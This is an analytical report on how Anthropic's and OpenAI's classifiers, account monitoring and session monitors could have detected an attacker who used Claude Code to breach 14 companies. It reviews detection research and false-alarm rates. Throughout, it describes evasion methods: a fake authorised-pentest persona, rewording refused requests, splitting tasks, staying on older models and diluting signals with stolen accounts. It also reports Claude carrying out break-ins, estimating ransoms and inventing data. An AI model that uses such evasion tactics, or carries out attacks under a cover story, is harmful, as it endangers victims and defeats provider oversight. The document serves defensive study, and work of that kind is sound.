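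Kashif reports that Fable also reroutes risky requests, sending them to Claude Opus, and flyingpenguin identifies the fallback as Opus 4.8. This sounds like OpenAI's arrangement with GPT-5.2, except that a hacker whose request Fable rerouted would probably still be blocked, because by mid-2026 Anthropic was blocking both prohibited and high-risk uses on its Opus and Sonnet models by default.

### How the attack fits the newer rules

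The table sorts the attacker's actions into Anthropic's categories for Fable 5. The placements are inferred from the policy's wording, not from running his prompts through the classifiers. Codex did the research on selling access and the checks on his own machines, so Anthropic's rules would not have governed them, but the table includes them because they help show the boundaries between the categories.

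| Stage of the attack | Closest match in Anthropic's policy | What the rules aim to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a target's public services | Low-risk dual use: scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Matching those services to published flaws | Low-risk dual use: finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
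| Writing exploit code | High-risk dual use: exploit development | Block |
| Breaking in with the exploit | High-risk dual use: gaining unauthorised access | Block |
| Collecting passwords and API keys | High-risk dual use: credential theft | Block |
| Copying whole databases to his own server | Prohibited use: exfiltration of stolen data | Block |
| Writing a "PENTEST-REPORT" | Probably high-risk dual use, as part of penetration testing | Probably block |
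| Ranking victims by ransom value | No clear match; general financial crime is out of scope | Leave to other safeguards |
| Taking the bitcoin wallet file | Wallet theft is out of scope, but moving stolen data is prohibited | Unclear |
| Guessing the wallet's password on hacked machines | Wallet theft is out of scope, but password guessing is high-risk dual use | Probably block |
| Researching how criminals sell access | Low-risk dual use: dark-web research | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
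| Checking his own machines for intruders | Benign use: incident response | Allow |

The request for the ransom ranking was the clearest sign that the user was an attacker, yet the cyber classifiers might have no rule against it. Their list of prohibited uses includes encrypting a victim's files for extortion but does not mention pricing stolen data. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the activities outside the cyber classifiers' scope, but does not specify which. The model's own refusals would also still apply.

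That omission would matter less if the blocks on earlier steps worked. The rules are meant to stop an attack when the user asks for exploit code, before any break-in. In this campaign, most of the policy violations came after the hacker had taken the data. A reliable block on exploits would have left him with only a list of servers and their probable flaws. He might have found a ready-made exploit online, but asking Claude to use it against a target is also on the high-risk list.

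His cover story of an authorised red-team exercise would also have worked against him on Fable. Its classifiers are supposed to block high-risk dual use, a category that explicitly includes penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounties.

### Coverage and judgement

The attacker probably succeeded in many of the break-ins because Opus 4.5 had no up-to-date classifier, but the newer classifier is not much better at detecting lies. Anthropic acknowledges that what separates legitimate high-risk work from an attack is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and expects to block such work until it can limit access to people it trusts. Opus 4.5 misjudged whether the attacker was authorised. Anthropic no longer relies on the classifier to make that judgement, so it also blocks honest penetration testers who lack verified access.

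Anthropic still wants to allow many scanning requests, so the difficulty of judging which ones come from criminals remains. A wider safety margin would catch more criminals, but also more legitimate users whose scans look the same.

The theft of the databases was closer to a pure gap in coverage, since no authorised test required the attacker to copy all that data to his own server. A classifier would still need some context to identify the theft, because an administrator making a backup also copies a database between machines, and the attacker claimed that he owned the systems. But he copied the data after using an exploit and searching for passwords, so a classifier that read the preceding commands would have had good reason to block the copying.

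If Kashif is right, Claude enforced a rule like this at least once. The attacker wanted data from the digital accounts of an individual and their family, and Claude refused however he framed the request, because authorised exercises do not target specific people. Uren and flyingpenguin contradict this account, writing that rewording always worked. If the refusal did hold, it was because the target contradicted the cover story, which Claude could recognise without knowing who the user was.

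It is unclear how often Fable's classifiers would have caught him. An attacker can split a job into smaller requests or pass off exploit code as ordinary debugging, which is on the benign list. Anthropic expects some people to find ways past the classifiers and invites security researchers to report them. This attacker's known methods, such as the tester persona and the AI-written engagement documents, mostly made his work look like an authorised test, so they should work less well against a classifier that blocks authorised tests too. However, he could have had Claude suggest better methods.

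He could also have avoided the classifier by staying on an older model. If he was still active in April, when Opus 4.7 came out, he only had to leave his settings unchanged. To prevent this, a provider has to put the same blocks on every model it still offers or withdraw the models that lack them. Neither step would affect models that run entirely on the user's own computer, and Uren thinks the attacker could now use one of those to automate his work to the same degree.

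## Why account monitoring was weakened by stolen credentials

Choosing an older model does not hide a user from account monitoring, which can cover days or weeks of activity. A single scan may look like an ordinary security test, but it looks more suspicious alongside scans of a dozen unrelated companies by the same customer. Monitoring works best when the person using an account is the person who opened it, and the man in the OALABS case had at least one login that belonged to somebody else.

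### What a provider can learn from an account

A provider has the details the customer gave at sign-up, such as an email address and, for a paid account, payment details. It can also see the internet address each request comes from, which gives a rough location and often shows whether the machine is in a home or a data centre. It may have a record of the account's earlier requests and of any that its classifiers flagged.

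Anthropic has begun to roll out identity checks, which require a government photo ID and a device with a camera, and says that users may see a verification prompt during "routine platform integrity checks". Claude Code has also sent Anthropic some clues about how it was being used. According to Malwarebytes, an independent developer took the program apart in mid-2026 and found that it subtly altered a line giving the date, depending on the computer's time zone and the address to which it was sending requests. It is unclear whether Anthropic was doing either in February, when the attacker stole the web developer's installation.

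If Anthropic decides that a customer has broken its rules, it can issue a warning, suspend the account or close it. Its reasons for a ban include repeated violations of its usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported location. For customers who connect their own software through the API, warnings depend on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior across their entire API account", so one flagged request may have no consequences.

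Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, the half-year in which this attacker was active. Users filed 398,000 appeals over the same months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, probably including large numbers of fake sign-ups, so they are weak evidence of how often the company catches hackers.

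OpenAI's rerouting system, introduced with GPT-5.3-Codex, also applied its checks to whole accounts at first, though OpenAI said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the model this attacker used, the OpenAI system card mentions only "scaling up our monitoring and enforcement pipeline".

Under OpenAI's later rules for GPT-5.6, an account that sends many risky-looking cybersecurity requests can face extra checks on everything it sends, including requests unrelated to security. Activity in Codex can also affect the same account's requests in ChatGPT. With this kind of account monitoring, an attacker who rewords a blocked request and tries again faces closer scrutiny the second time, but only if he is still using the same account.

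### How the copied installation hid the attacker

Claude Code can keep a user's login in a file on the machine where it runs, so anyone who copies the whole server can get a program that is already signed in. Security Arsenal's *Infostealers Targeting Claude Accounts* (2026), a security firm's guide for victims, warns that a login stolen this way can keep working after the owner changes the password. According to HEAL Security, the attacker's copies included the login tokens as well as the full history.

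To Anthropic, requests made with the copied login would have seemed to come from the web developer. The account had the developer's payment details and months of harmless work on websites, so an investigator who looked up the owner would have found the wrong person. (The attacker could also have signed in to the stolen installation with a different account, in which case this would not apply.)

The developer's history would also have diluted any warning signs. Suppose Anthropic reviewed every account on which a safeguard had stopped a request in more than 2% of sessions (a made-up figure, since the company does not publish its thresholds). If the attacker had run 200 sessions on his own account and a safeguard had stopped a request in nine of them, his rate would have been 4.5%, enough to trigger a review. If the account had also held 800 of the developer's web design sessions, the rate would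 have been 0.9%, below the threshold.

A rule that simply counted violations would avoid this problem, but it would also flag honest people who use Claude heavily and collect a few false positives over time. Looking only at the past week would exclude the old sessions, but it might not have removed the dilution. OALABS found that the developer and the attacker were both using the same installation, so if the developer was still working, new harmless sessions kept arriving alongside the attacks.

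The attacker could have evaded even a simple count of violations per account by spreading his requests over several accounts. Help Net Security reported that he had other stolen Claude installations stored in his folder. Nine violations might get a single account banned but lead only to warnings if split evenly across three. He may never have done this on purpose, and some of the stored logins may have stopped working.

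### Who a ban would have hurt

If Anthropic had banned the developer's account, the developer would have lost a working tool and had to appeal. The appeal would have blamed a hacker for the activity, which is also what a guilty customer might do. Meanwhile, the attacker could have unpacked another installation and continued.

The ban would still have taken away one of the attacker's logins, and it might have been the developer's first sign that someone had broken into the server.

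Blocking an account can cut off more innocent people when many people share it. Under the current rules for OpenAI's most capable security models, a company that builds a product on the API can attach a separate identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can cut off only the suspicious user. Without these identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation because of what one user did, or what a thief did with that user's login.

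Signing out a stolen session does much less harm to the victim. Kovacs's *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* describes how Anthropic did this in August 2026 for customers whose computers had infostealers, programs that secretly copy saved passwords and login tokens. After detecting someone using the stolen sessions, Anthropic signed those sessions out, removed the customers' saved payment methods, and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised.

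Anthropic can notice at least some account takeovers. In the August case, it believed that a thief was picking Claude sessions from a large set of stolen data, and the same pattern across many accounts is probably easier to spot than one copied server. Signing out the web developer's sessions would have made the attacker's copy of the login useless, with very little inconvenience to the developer. But if the attacker still had access to the developer's server, he could have waited for the developer to sign in again and copied the new login.

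### The signals that remained

The theft left traces that a provider could in principle have noticed, such as a change of hosting company. The attacker copied the developer's server from Hetzner to a machine at Vultr, so requests from the same account would have started to arrive from a new host. But he made that copy two weeks after the break-in, and anything he ran on the developer's own server before then would have come from its usual address.

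A new host is weak evidence of credential theft, because developers often move their work between servers. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user wonders whether working through remote desktops and several devices could look like account sharing to an automated system. A provider that treated every new machine as a sign of theft would inconvenience many legitimate customers.

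Overlapping use is somewhat more suspicious. If two people were using the login at once, Anthropic might have received requests from two hosting companies within the same few minutes. But a legitimate developer running several coding agents in parallel on different machines can produce the same pattern.

More careful thieves can hide their location. Okta, a company that makes login software, describes "anti-detect" browsers that load stolen session data and send the traffic through proxies. These can defeat "impossible travel" alarms, which go off when an account is used in two distant places within too short a time to travel between them.

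The change of work was a much stronger signal. After months of website design, the account's user began scanning strangers' servers, writing exploits and copying databases. A web developer might test the security of a client's site, but would be unlikely to test one unconnected company after another. The attacker's story about an authorised exercise explained each request individually, but not why a web designer had suddenly become a penetration tester while still designing websites.

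If he used the same login when he asked for help with his résumé, the account also contained a job application in a name other than the account holder's. That would be weak evidence of a stolen login, since many people help their friends with applications.

To detect a change in a customer's work, a provider has to keep a record of what the customer normally does and compare new activity with it. Most of the alarms would be about customers who had changed jobs or started learning about security. But the combination of a new host, overlapping use and a sudden move into hacking is less common, and would have justified asking the user to sign in again or show ID. The developer could have passed either check. The attacker would probably have failed an identity check on that account, though he had other accounts to try.

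The public record does not show whether Anthropic or OpenAI noticed any of these signals. The archived installations are also inconclusive. The attacker may have needed spares because Anthropic kept closing his accounts, or he may just have saved everything he stole.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI could each see

The attacker used Claude for the break-ins and Codex mainly for background questions, so Anthropic and OpenAI saw very different requests. According to VPNCentral, he also had Codex review reports.

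Anthropic could have recognised an attack without knowing about the Codex sessions, because its own sessions included the break-ins. OpenAI had less evidence, because the attacker's questions could have come from someone innocent. A journalist or a security analyst might ask how criminals sell network access, and anyone might ask about a strange process on a server. Both would have looked much more suspicious to someone who knew that the attacker had just copied a company's database.

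The companies would have needed something common to both sets of requests to connect them. Names and payment cards might not have matched, since he used other people's logins for Claude and it is unclear whose account he used for Codex. But he ran both agents on the same hijacked server, so for a while the requests to both companies presumably came from one internet address.

Providers exchange some information. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex mentions work towards a shared understanding of cyber threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This sounds like an exchange of general knowledge, from which OpenAI would not learn that a particular server was attacking companies that afternoon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, says the company shared intelligence about the operations it had disrupted with authorities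 and industry partners, where appropriate.

Faster sharing could harm the owner of a stolen account. If Anthropic had passed on the web developer's name as a suspected hacker, the developer might have lost access to both companies' products. Sharing the attacking server's address would have been safer, although that server also had an innocent owner.

### The trade in stolen AI access

Stolen logins are easy to get. Okta examined a batch of infostealer data that someone had released for free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected machines, 404 of which held login tokens for Anthropic. There were 561 different Anthropic tokens, and 164 of them had not expired when the data came out, though some of those may still have been useless, for example because the owner had signed out. The batch also contained 24 working API keys for four AI services, including OpenAI's.

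OpenAI's customers have the same problem. IT Brew (2026) reported on IBM research that found 300,000 stolen ChatGPT credentials. Aikido, a security company, found a malicious software package that stole the file containing a Codex user's login. The file includes a token that does not expire, so a thief could impersonate the user indefinitely.

Some thieves sell the credentials they steal. Gizmodo describes vendors on Telegram who offer discounted access to Claude, ChatGPT and other AI tools. In its September report, Anthropic says that fraudulent resellers bring in new stolen keys and tokens as they use up the old ones. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold customers discounted "Claude" that was really a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic logins for sale to other resellers.

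Anthropic says criminals can use stolen AI credentials as "loot" to sell, as "compute" that someone else pays for, and as "cover", because the activity appears to be the owner's. The attacker in the OALABS case got at least compute and cover. The cover may have been accidental, since he gave Claude his own résumé, and free use of an expensive model would have been reason enough to steal the credentials. Okta mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in AI credits through one stolen API key.

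Other attackers have used stolen keys more systematically. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. The hacktivist built a scanner to find API keys that developers had accidentally left in public containers, which are ready-to-run software packages shared online. The scanner checked which keys worked, and another program rotated requests among them so that the requests blended in with the key owners' own traffic. Rotating keys has the same effect as switching between archived Claude installations, but it is automatic.

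The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month using only stolen keys. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had broken into at least 14 of them. These are not the 14 companies in the OALABS case.

Anthropic's second example involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. They also stole victims' AI keys during their break-ins, and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A different hacker broke into an AI vendor's testing system and took working keys for several providers. He switched to them automatically and continued attacking the vendor and others at the vendor's expense.

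Anthropic eventually found all of these people, so account monitoring can still work when credentials are stolen. But the company can only report the cases it found, and others may have lasted longer. Some owners may also have cancelled their keys before Anthropic stepped in.

The main difficulty is that attackers can steal data before monitoring detects them. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the attackers took about three hours to get from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems. A key that works for three weeks gives them about 500 hours. Anthropic could have spared this attacker's later victims by spotting the web developer's stolen login after a week or two, but the first companies would already have lost their data. To protect those companies, Anthropic would have had to recognise the attack during the session.

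## Telling an attack from a security test over a whole session

A break-in and an authorised security test begin in much the same way. The evidence that distinguishes them usually appears later in the session, and some of it appears only when someone compares several sessions. A provider that waits for more evidence will wrongly accuse fewer users, but it also gives an attacker more time to copy data.

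### From one request to many sessions

A request to scan a server could come from its owner, a hired consultant or a thief, and the agent may run the same command for all three. Experts disagree even about how technically dangerous a request is, which should be easier to judge than the motive behind it. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked three security researchers to rate 430 requests for a proof of concept, a small demonstration that a flaw is real. The scale ran from 1 to 4, with higher ratings meaning that a correct answer would need less work to turn into an attack. When two researchers rated the same request, they gave it the same number only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether it was safe (1 or 2) or risky (3 or 4) 82.4% of the time.

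A whole session shows what happened before and after each command. If the user has described the scope of the test, the provider can compare it with the machines the agent attacks. The provider can also see whether a password came from the client or from a hacked server, and where the data went. Once the agent had copied whole databases to an outside server, many of the break-ins at the 14 companies could at best have been explained as a reckless test of a single client.

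The claim to be running a security test becomes much less plausible over many sessions. A consultant at a busy security firm might well test 14 unrelated companies in a few months, so the number of targets alone doesn't prove an attack. But each of those clients would have its own contract, dates and list of permitted machines. This attacker had only documents that an AI had written for him, and he stole data from all of his supposed clients.

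Credentials can also link sessions. Testers often reuse a password they have found to show the client how far an intruder could get, but they stay within that client's systems. If any of the credentials this attacker gave the agents came from an earlier victim, Anthropic could in principle have matched them with keys Claude had collected in a previous session.

Estimates of what stolen data might earn are also stronger evidence of an attack when they recur over several sessions. An honest security report could include one estimate, but a new one after every break-in, for one unrelated company after another, suggests that the user is pricing the data for sale.

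### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles a million security-related sessions and that one in a thousand is malicious (the base rate). If its monitor flags 90% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the legitimate ones, it catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate sessions. Only 900 of its 10,890 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

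The table keeps the same made-up million sessions and the same 90% detection rate, and changes only the false-positive rate.

| Legitimate sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,900 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 49,950 | 900 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 900 | 90% |

Catching more attacks would help much less. With a 1% false positive rate, only about 9% of a monitor's alarms would be real attacks, even if it caught every attack.

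One remedy is to wait for a second alarm about the same user, but the two alarms are not independent. If a penetration tester's work triggers an alarm on Monday, the same work will probably trigger another on Tuesday. The second alarm is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the alarms were independent. In that case, because an alarm in this example is 90 times as likely in a malicious session as in a legitimate one, the chance that the user was malicious would rise from 8% after the first alarm to about 89% after the second.

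Counting flags also works badly for people who use an agent a lot. If each session has a 1% chance of a false flag, a legitimate user has a 63% chance of at least one flag after 100 sessions and a 99.996% chance after 1,000. The expected number of flags after 1,000 sessions is ten. This attacker's logs also contained ten policy violations, so on these assumptions the count alone could not distinguish him from an honest researcher who used the agent heavily.

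Honest researchers also trigger such flags. OALABS got several Claude policy violations while building the software it used to analyse the attacker's logs.

A second alarm is more informative when it rests on a different kind of evidence from the first. Penetration testers routinely write exploits. They sometimes move on to a new company, and they almost never ask which of their clients would pay the largest ransom. A user who does all three is much more suspicious than one who writes three exploits.

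### Monitors that follow the whole task

Attackers can split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) built a collection of such tasks and found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) took 582 harmful tasks, each with three to thirteen parts, and 583 harmless ones from that collection. It used an AI model to play out the tasks as conversations between a user and an AI agent with simulated tools, then tested 17 monitor set-ups on the resulting benchmark.

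A monitor caught 78% of the harmful tasks when it read only the agent's latest message and 96% when it read the whole conversation up to that point, while flagging at most 10% of the harmless tasks. But at a 10% false-positive rate, shown in the top row of the table, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

The monitors also often raised their first flag too early or too late. In one example, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, starts to send it at message 25 and emails stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. Pramod and colleagues counted the timing as right only if the first flag came between the agent's first clearly harmful step and the completion of the attack, here between messages 25 and 68. The monitor that caught 96% of the attacks got the timing right in only 17%. The best set-up, which got it right in 50%, first picks out the relevant passages and then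 scores them, so it needs two model calls for every message from the agent.

Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps. A provider that acts at that stage is again judging steps that honest testers also take. With most of the models tested, monitors that focused on the agent's actions also flagged 28–48% of the conversations in which the agent had refused the harmful request as soon as it came up. Pramod and colleagues count these as false positives because no harm followed. But a refused attempt at a crime is still useful evidence about the user for a provider that monitors accounts.

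A safeguard can act too late to be useful. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, provider filters sometimes stopped a task after the agent had done much of the work. With Claude Opus 4.8, the agent used an average of about 247,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before a refusal. In 12 refused tasks, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working exploit or demonstration in the folder. By contrast, 863 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate.

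### The cost of watching every step

Running a second large model on every step is expensive, so providers are interested in probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained one for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. They divided each session into parts and labelled each one harmful or harmless so that the probe could learn where the harm began.

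In one synthetic test session, a user asks the agent to resume a "billing offboarding run" and list what it will wipe. The probe flags nothing at this point. Later the user asks the agent to overwrite the company's ledger so that nobody can recover it, and the probe flags both the request and the agent's response. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model given the same text, flags neither.

On 6,282 test sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful parts and wrongly flagged 5.44% of the sessions that contained no harm. Kimi K3 caught 72.7% when set to the same limit on false alarms. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor, beside the four that ran Beam, reduced output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Running it on one of those four reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

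At the same setting, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, or about 18 of them. The false-positive rate was almost ten times higher in the main test because its harmless sessions were deliberately difficult. Security professionals, whom a provider would most need to tell apart from this attacker, would probably see a rate closer to 5% than to 0.56%. The probe and the text monitors also got worse at finding harm as sessions grew longer.

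For single requests, the general-purpose models did better when the limit on false alarms was strict. Alfano and colleagues tried 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones about security. At the strict setting, their probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2% of the harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged 0.13%. At those rates, in the made-up million sessions, about 3% of the probe's alarms would be right, compared with about 31% of Kimi K3's. But Kimi K3 flagged only one of the 750 harmless requests, so its true false-alarm rate could easily be several times higher.

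A provider can combine the two methods. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which a probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, fewer than 10% of the total, to a large model. The combination made fewer errors than the large model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. Google has since deployed probes informed by this research.

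Kramár and colleagues explain that false alarms are especially hard to avoid in cybersecurity because harmful prompts closely resemble valuable defensive ones, and somewhat resemble ordinary coding requests. They also found that probes trained on short texts performed poorly on long ones, though better designs partly fixed this. They looked for harm in what users send to the model. This attacker's own prompts were vague, so a monitor that checked only those would have had little evidence of an attack.

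### Reading a thousand sessions

Someone still has to decide what to do about an alarm, and a long session can be too much for a person to read. OALABS had so many sessions that its researchers asked Claude to write a program, ASF Triage, to help. Putting the sessions in chronological order showed them clearly how the installation had passed from the web developer to the attacker.

The OALABS team also had a large advantage over a provider because they knew from the start that the folder came from a hacked server. They did not have to find one malicious session among a thousand legitimate ones. One member of the team doubts that even people can tell a test from an attack, but this seems much truer of separate tasks than of the whole folder, which left the team in no doubt that it was an attack.

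Shorter records can help both people and automatic monitors. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) reports that monitors typically caught 65–85% of malicious tasks in which an agent operated a computer, and did better on ordinary malicious prompts. Summarising the agent's work and then summarising those summaries improved the results, especially when a stronger model did the monitoring.

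A system in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) writes a short description of each action and its visible result, and the monitor reads these descriptions instead of the raw history. This takes considerably less compute, and the descriptions add no delay because the system writes them while the agent is working. The system is designed to catch agents that stray from what the user wanted, so the paper does not show how well the method would work when the user is the criminal.

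*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) instead picks out the decisions that a person most needs to check and connects them to evidence of what the agent did. It, too, is meant for users supervising their own agents. A reviewer at Anthropic or OpenAI would want the same kind of record, but of different decisions, such as the first use of an exploit or the first transfer of a database.

A summary can also hide an attack by repeating the user's lie as fact, for example that the agent "continued the authorised penetration test". A more useful summary would list what the agent did to which machines, and either leave out the user's stated reason or mark it as unconfirmed.

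Sometimes an agent's own notes are enough to identify an attack, largely without the rest of the log. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a simulated Claude Code summary from an extortion campaign. It lists breaking into companies, turning access into money, setting up anonymous channels for extortion and moving on to the next victim.

### Connecting sessions and accounts

A monitor that judges each session separately will miss attacks that users spread over several sessions. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested this with 336 scenarios drawn from simulated attacks and real ChatGPT conversations. When a model judged each session separately, 96.2% of its alarms were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks.

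Their alternative, Magnet, keeps a checklist for each user. For a phishing attack, the list might contain a login page that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for putting the page online. Magnet permanently ticks off each item that a session produces, and flags the user once enough of the list is complete. It caught 75.0% of the attacks, and about 95% of its alarms were right, calculated from the scores that Isak and Dressman report.

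These percentages depend on attacks being common in the test. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the session-by-session detector had a false-positive rate of roughly 1.8%. At that rate, if only one scenario in a thousand were an attack, 2–3% of its alarms would be for real attacks.

Magnet reads only what the agent produces, not the reasons the user gives, so this attacker's story about an authorised exercise would not have affected it. But an honest penetration tester also accumulates exploits, passwords and access to databases. The harmless conversations used to test Magnet came from the general public, so we don't know how many penetration testers it would flag. The checklist would need items such as a second unrelated victim or a ransom estimate to distinguish this attacker from a tester. Magnet also keeps separate lists for each user, so the attacker's use of stolen accounts could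 have split the evidence among several lists.

Giving a model the complete history is simpler, but it may not work. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this on two sets of 54 scenarios. In the harder set, some attacks were invisible in any single session. Detection rates fell by about half on this set, both for a model that judged sessions one at a time and for a model that read every prompt in one long log. The logs were well within the length the model could accept, so it apparently failed to connect evidence it had been given.

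A third version, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments, held up best. Azarafrooz used one family of models and unpolished prompts, and presents the results as a first look at the problem. A similar method that Isak and Dressman tried, which kept 20 messages, caught 72.0% of their attacks, compared with Magnet's 75.0%. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the difference is about five attacks, which is too few to settle which method is better.

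A provider can also look for related activity in different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an ordinary monitor first scores each conversation. The system then groups similar conversations from different users and runs a second model when a group has accumulated enough suspicious material. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay because the second model rarely ran.

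Brown and colleagues hid attack campaigns in simulated traffic. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new system caught 81–87% of the campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4–3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor, which judged each conversation separately, caught 75% with a 2.7% false-positive rate. When the ratio rose to a hundred to one, the new system caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor 55%. Both had a false-positive rate of 1.47%, which would mean interrupting about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. Even at that ratio, harmful conversations would be roughly ten times as common as in the made-up million.

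This might have connected the attacker's sessions even if he had switched between stolen accounts. But similar wording is weak evidence that the same person is using two accounts, because thousands of honest testers ask for the same scans and exploits. The system would work better if it also compared where the stolen data went, because unrelated testers would have no reason to send it to the same server.

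### The extortion campaign of August 2025

Anthropic has caught campaigns like this one. In August 2025 it described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially from at least 17 organisations in one month. The victims included government, healthcare and emergency services. The criminal's standing instruction file contained a familiar cover story about testing networks under official support contracts.

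Several of the warning signs from the 14 breaches had already appeared. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems, tried stolen credentials on the victims' networks and organised the stolen data for sale. It studied victims' finances to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000, and wrote "profit plans" with several ways to make money from each victim.

Anthropic does not say which of these signs exposed the criminal, or how long the campaign had been running before Anthropic detected it. By then, ransom notes had already appeared on victims' machines. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared technical details with partners, and began developing a classifier for this kind of activity and a second detection method. The need for both suggests that its existing safeguards could not reliably catch the pattern.

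The man who breached the 14 companies began at most about six months later, and he also had Claude estimate ransoms. The new classifier may have been unfinished, or it may have flagged him without blocking his requests. If it was running and never flagged him, it missed an attack very similar to the one Anthropic had designed it to detect.

### The espionage campaign of autumn 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives more detail on the suspected Chinese espionage campaign against about 30 targets that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The operators posed as employees of real security firms. Their own software split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate, gave the tasks to separate copies of Claude, and kept track of the whole attack. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work.

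According to the report, "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Anthropic also noticed thousands of requests at peak times, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Anthropic does not say whether this speed triggered the detection. The speed is evidence of automation, but a software company running many coding agents could send requests that quickly too.

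After detecting the activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and banned accounts as it found them. It does not say when the attack began, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took. By then, the group had broken into a handful of its targets. In an example from the report, Claude takes two to six hours to search a database and extract its contents, so an attacker who kept even one account for part of those ten days had time for several thefts.

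Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code* quotes Anthropic as saying that higher-risk attackers stand out by the automation they build around a model. The man in the OALABS case mostly used Claude Code as it came, so a rule that looked for elaborate automation could easily have rated him as low risk while he was breaking into companies.

### What outside researchers disputed

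Some researchers doubted the espionage report. mbgsec (2025), a security blog, complained that Anthropic had shared no code, network recordings or indicators of compromise, the traces other defenders can look for on their own systems. It also asked why Chinese spies would use an American company's product when they had plenty of Chinese models. That is a fair question, but they may have thought Claude was better at the job.

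*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* collects further objections. Independent researchers said that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human help and were not much better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Critics also pointed to the low success rate and to Anthropic's admission that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data.

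Later evidence weakens the doubts about what agents can do. In the OALABS logs, Claude handles most of the steps of a break-in for a man with little skill, and Axios reports that the logs Talos studied come from hackers of all skill levels. Saebo and colleagues mention a more striking case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without a person directing them. Beaumont's point about novelty is better supported, since this attacker also relied on known flaws.

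The complaint about missing detail is still justified. According to the article, Anthropic did not explain how it had detected the attack, and the phrase "sustained nature" does not specify what its monitors measured. Anthropic also has not said how many honest users the same monitors flagged, or how many similar campaigns it found only later. Without those numbers, we cannot tell from two successful detections how likely Anthropic was to catch a third attacker.

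OpenAI has given a slightly clearer account of one detection. Hyrax (2026) summarises an investigation by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, into another hacker who had set up several AI coding tools. OpenAI's safeguards refused requests from an account probably linked to him. The repeated attempts led OpenAI to flag and disable the account before Unit 42 contacted the company. Counting refusals can work well when the safeguards refuse most of what an attacker asks for, but the man who breached the 14 companies was blocked so rarely that there would have been very little to count.

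## What stricter blocking costs defenders

If Anthropic and OpenAI had blocked more requests, they would have refused the attacker more often, but also many of the people who defend companies. Claude's safeguards interrupted OALABS's work on the program that read the attacker's logs. In the editor's note to the OALABS post, Sergei, a reverse engineer, argues against "further crippling these models with additional false-positives" for legitimate testers. He adds that the attacker could probably have done the same work with less restrictive models such as Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If he is right, more blocking would mostly have hindered legitimate users.

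### Defenders who could not get help

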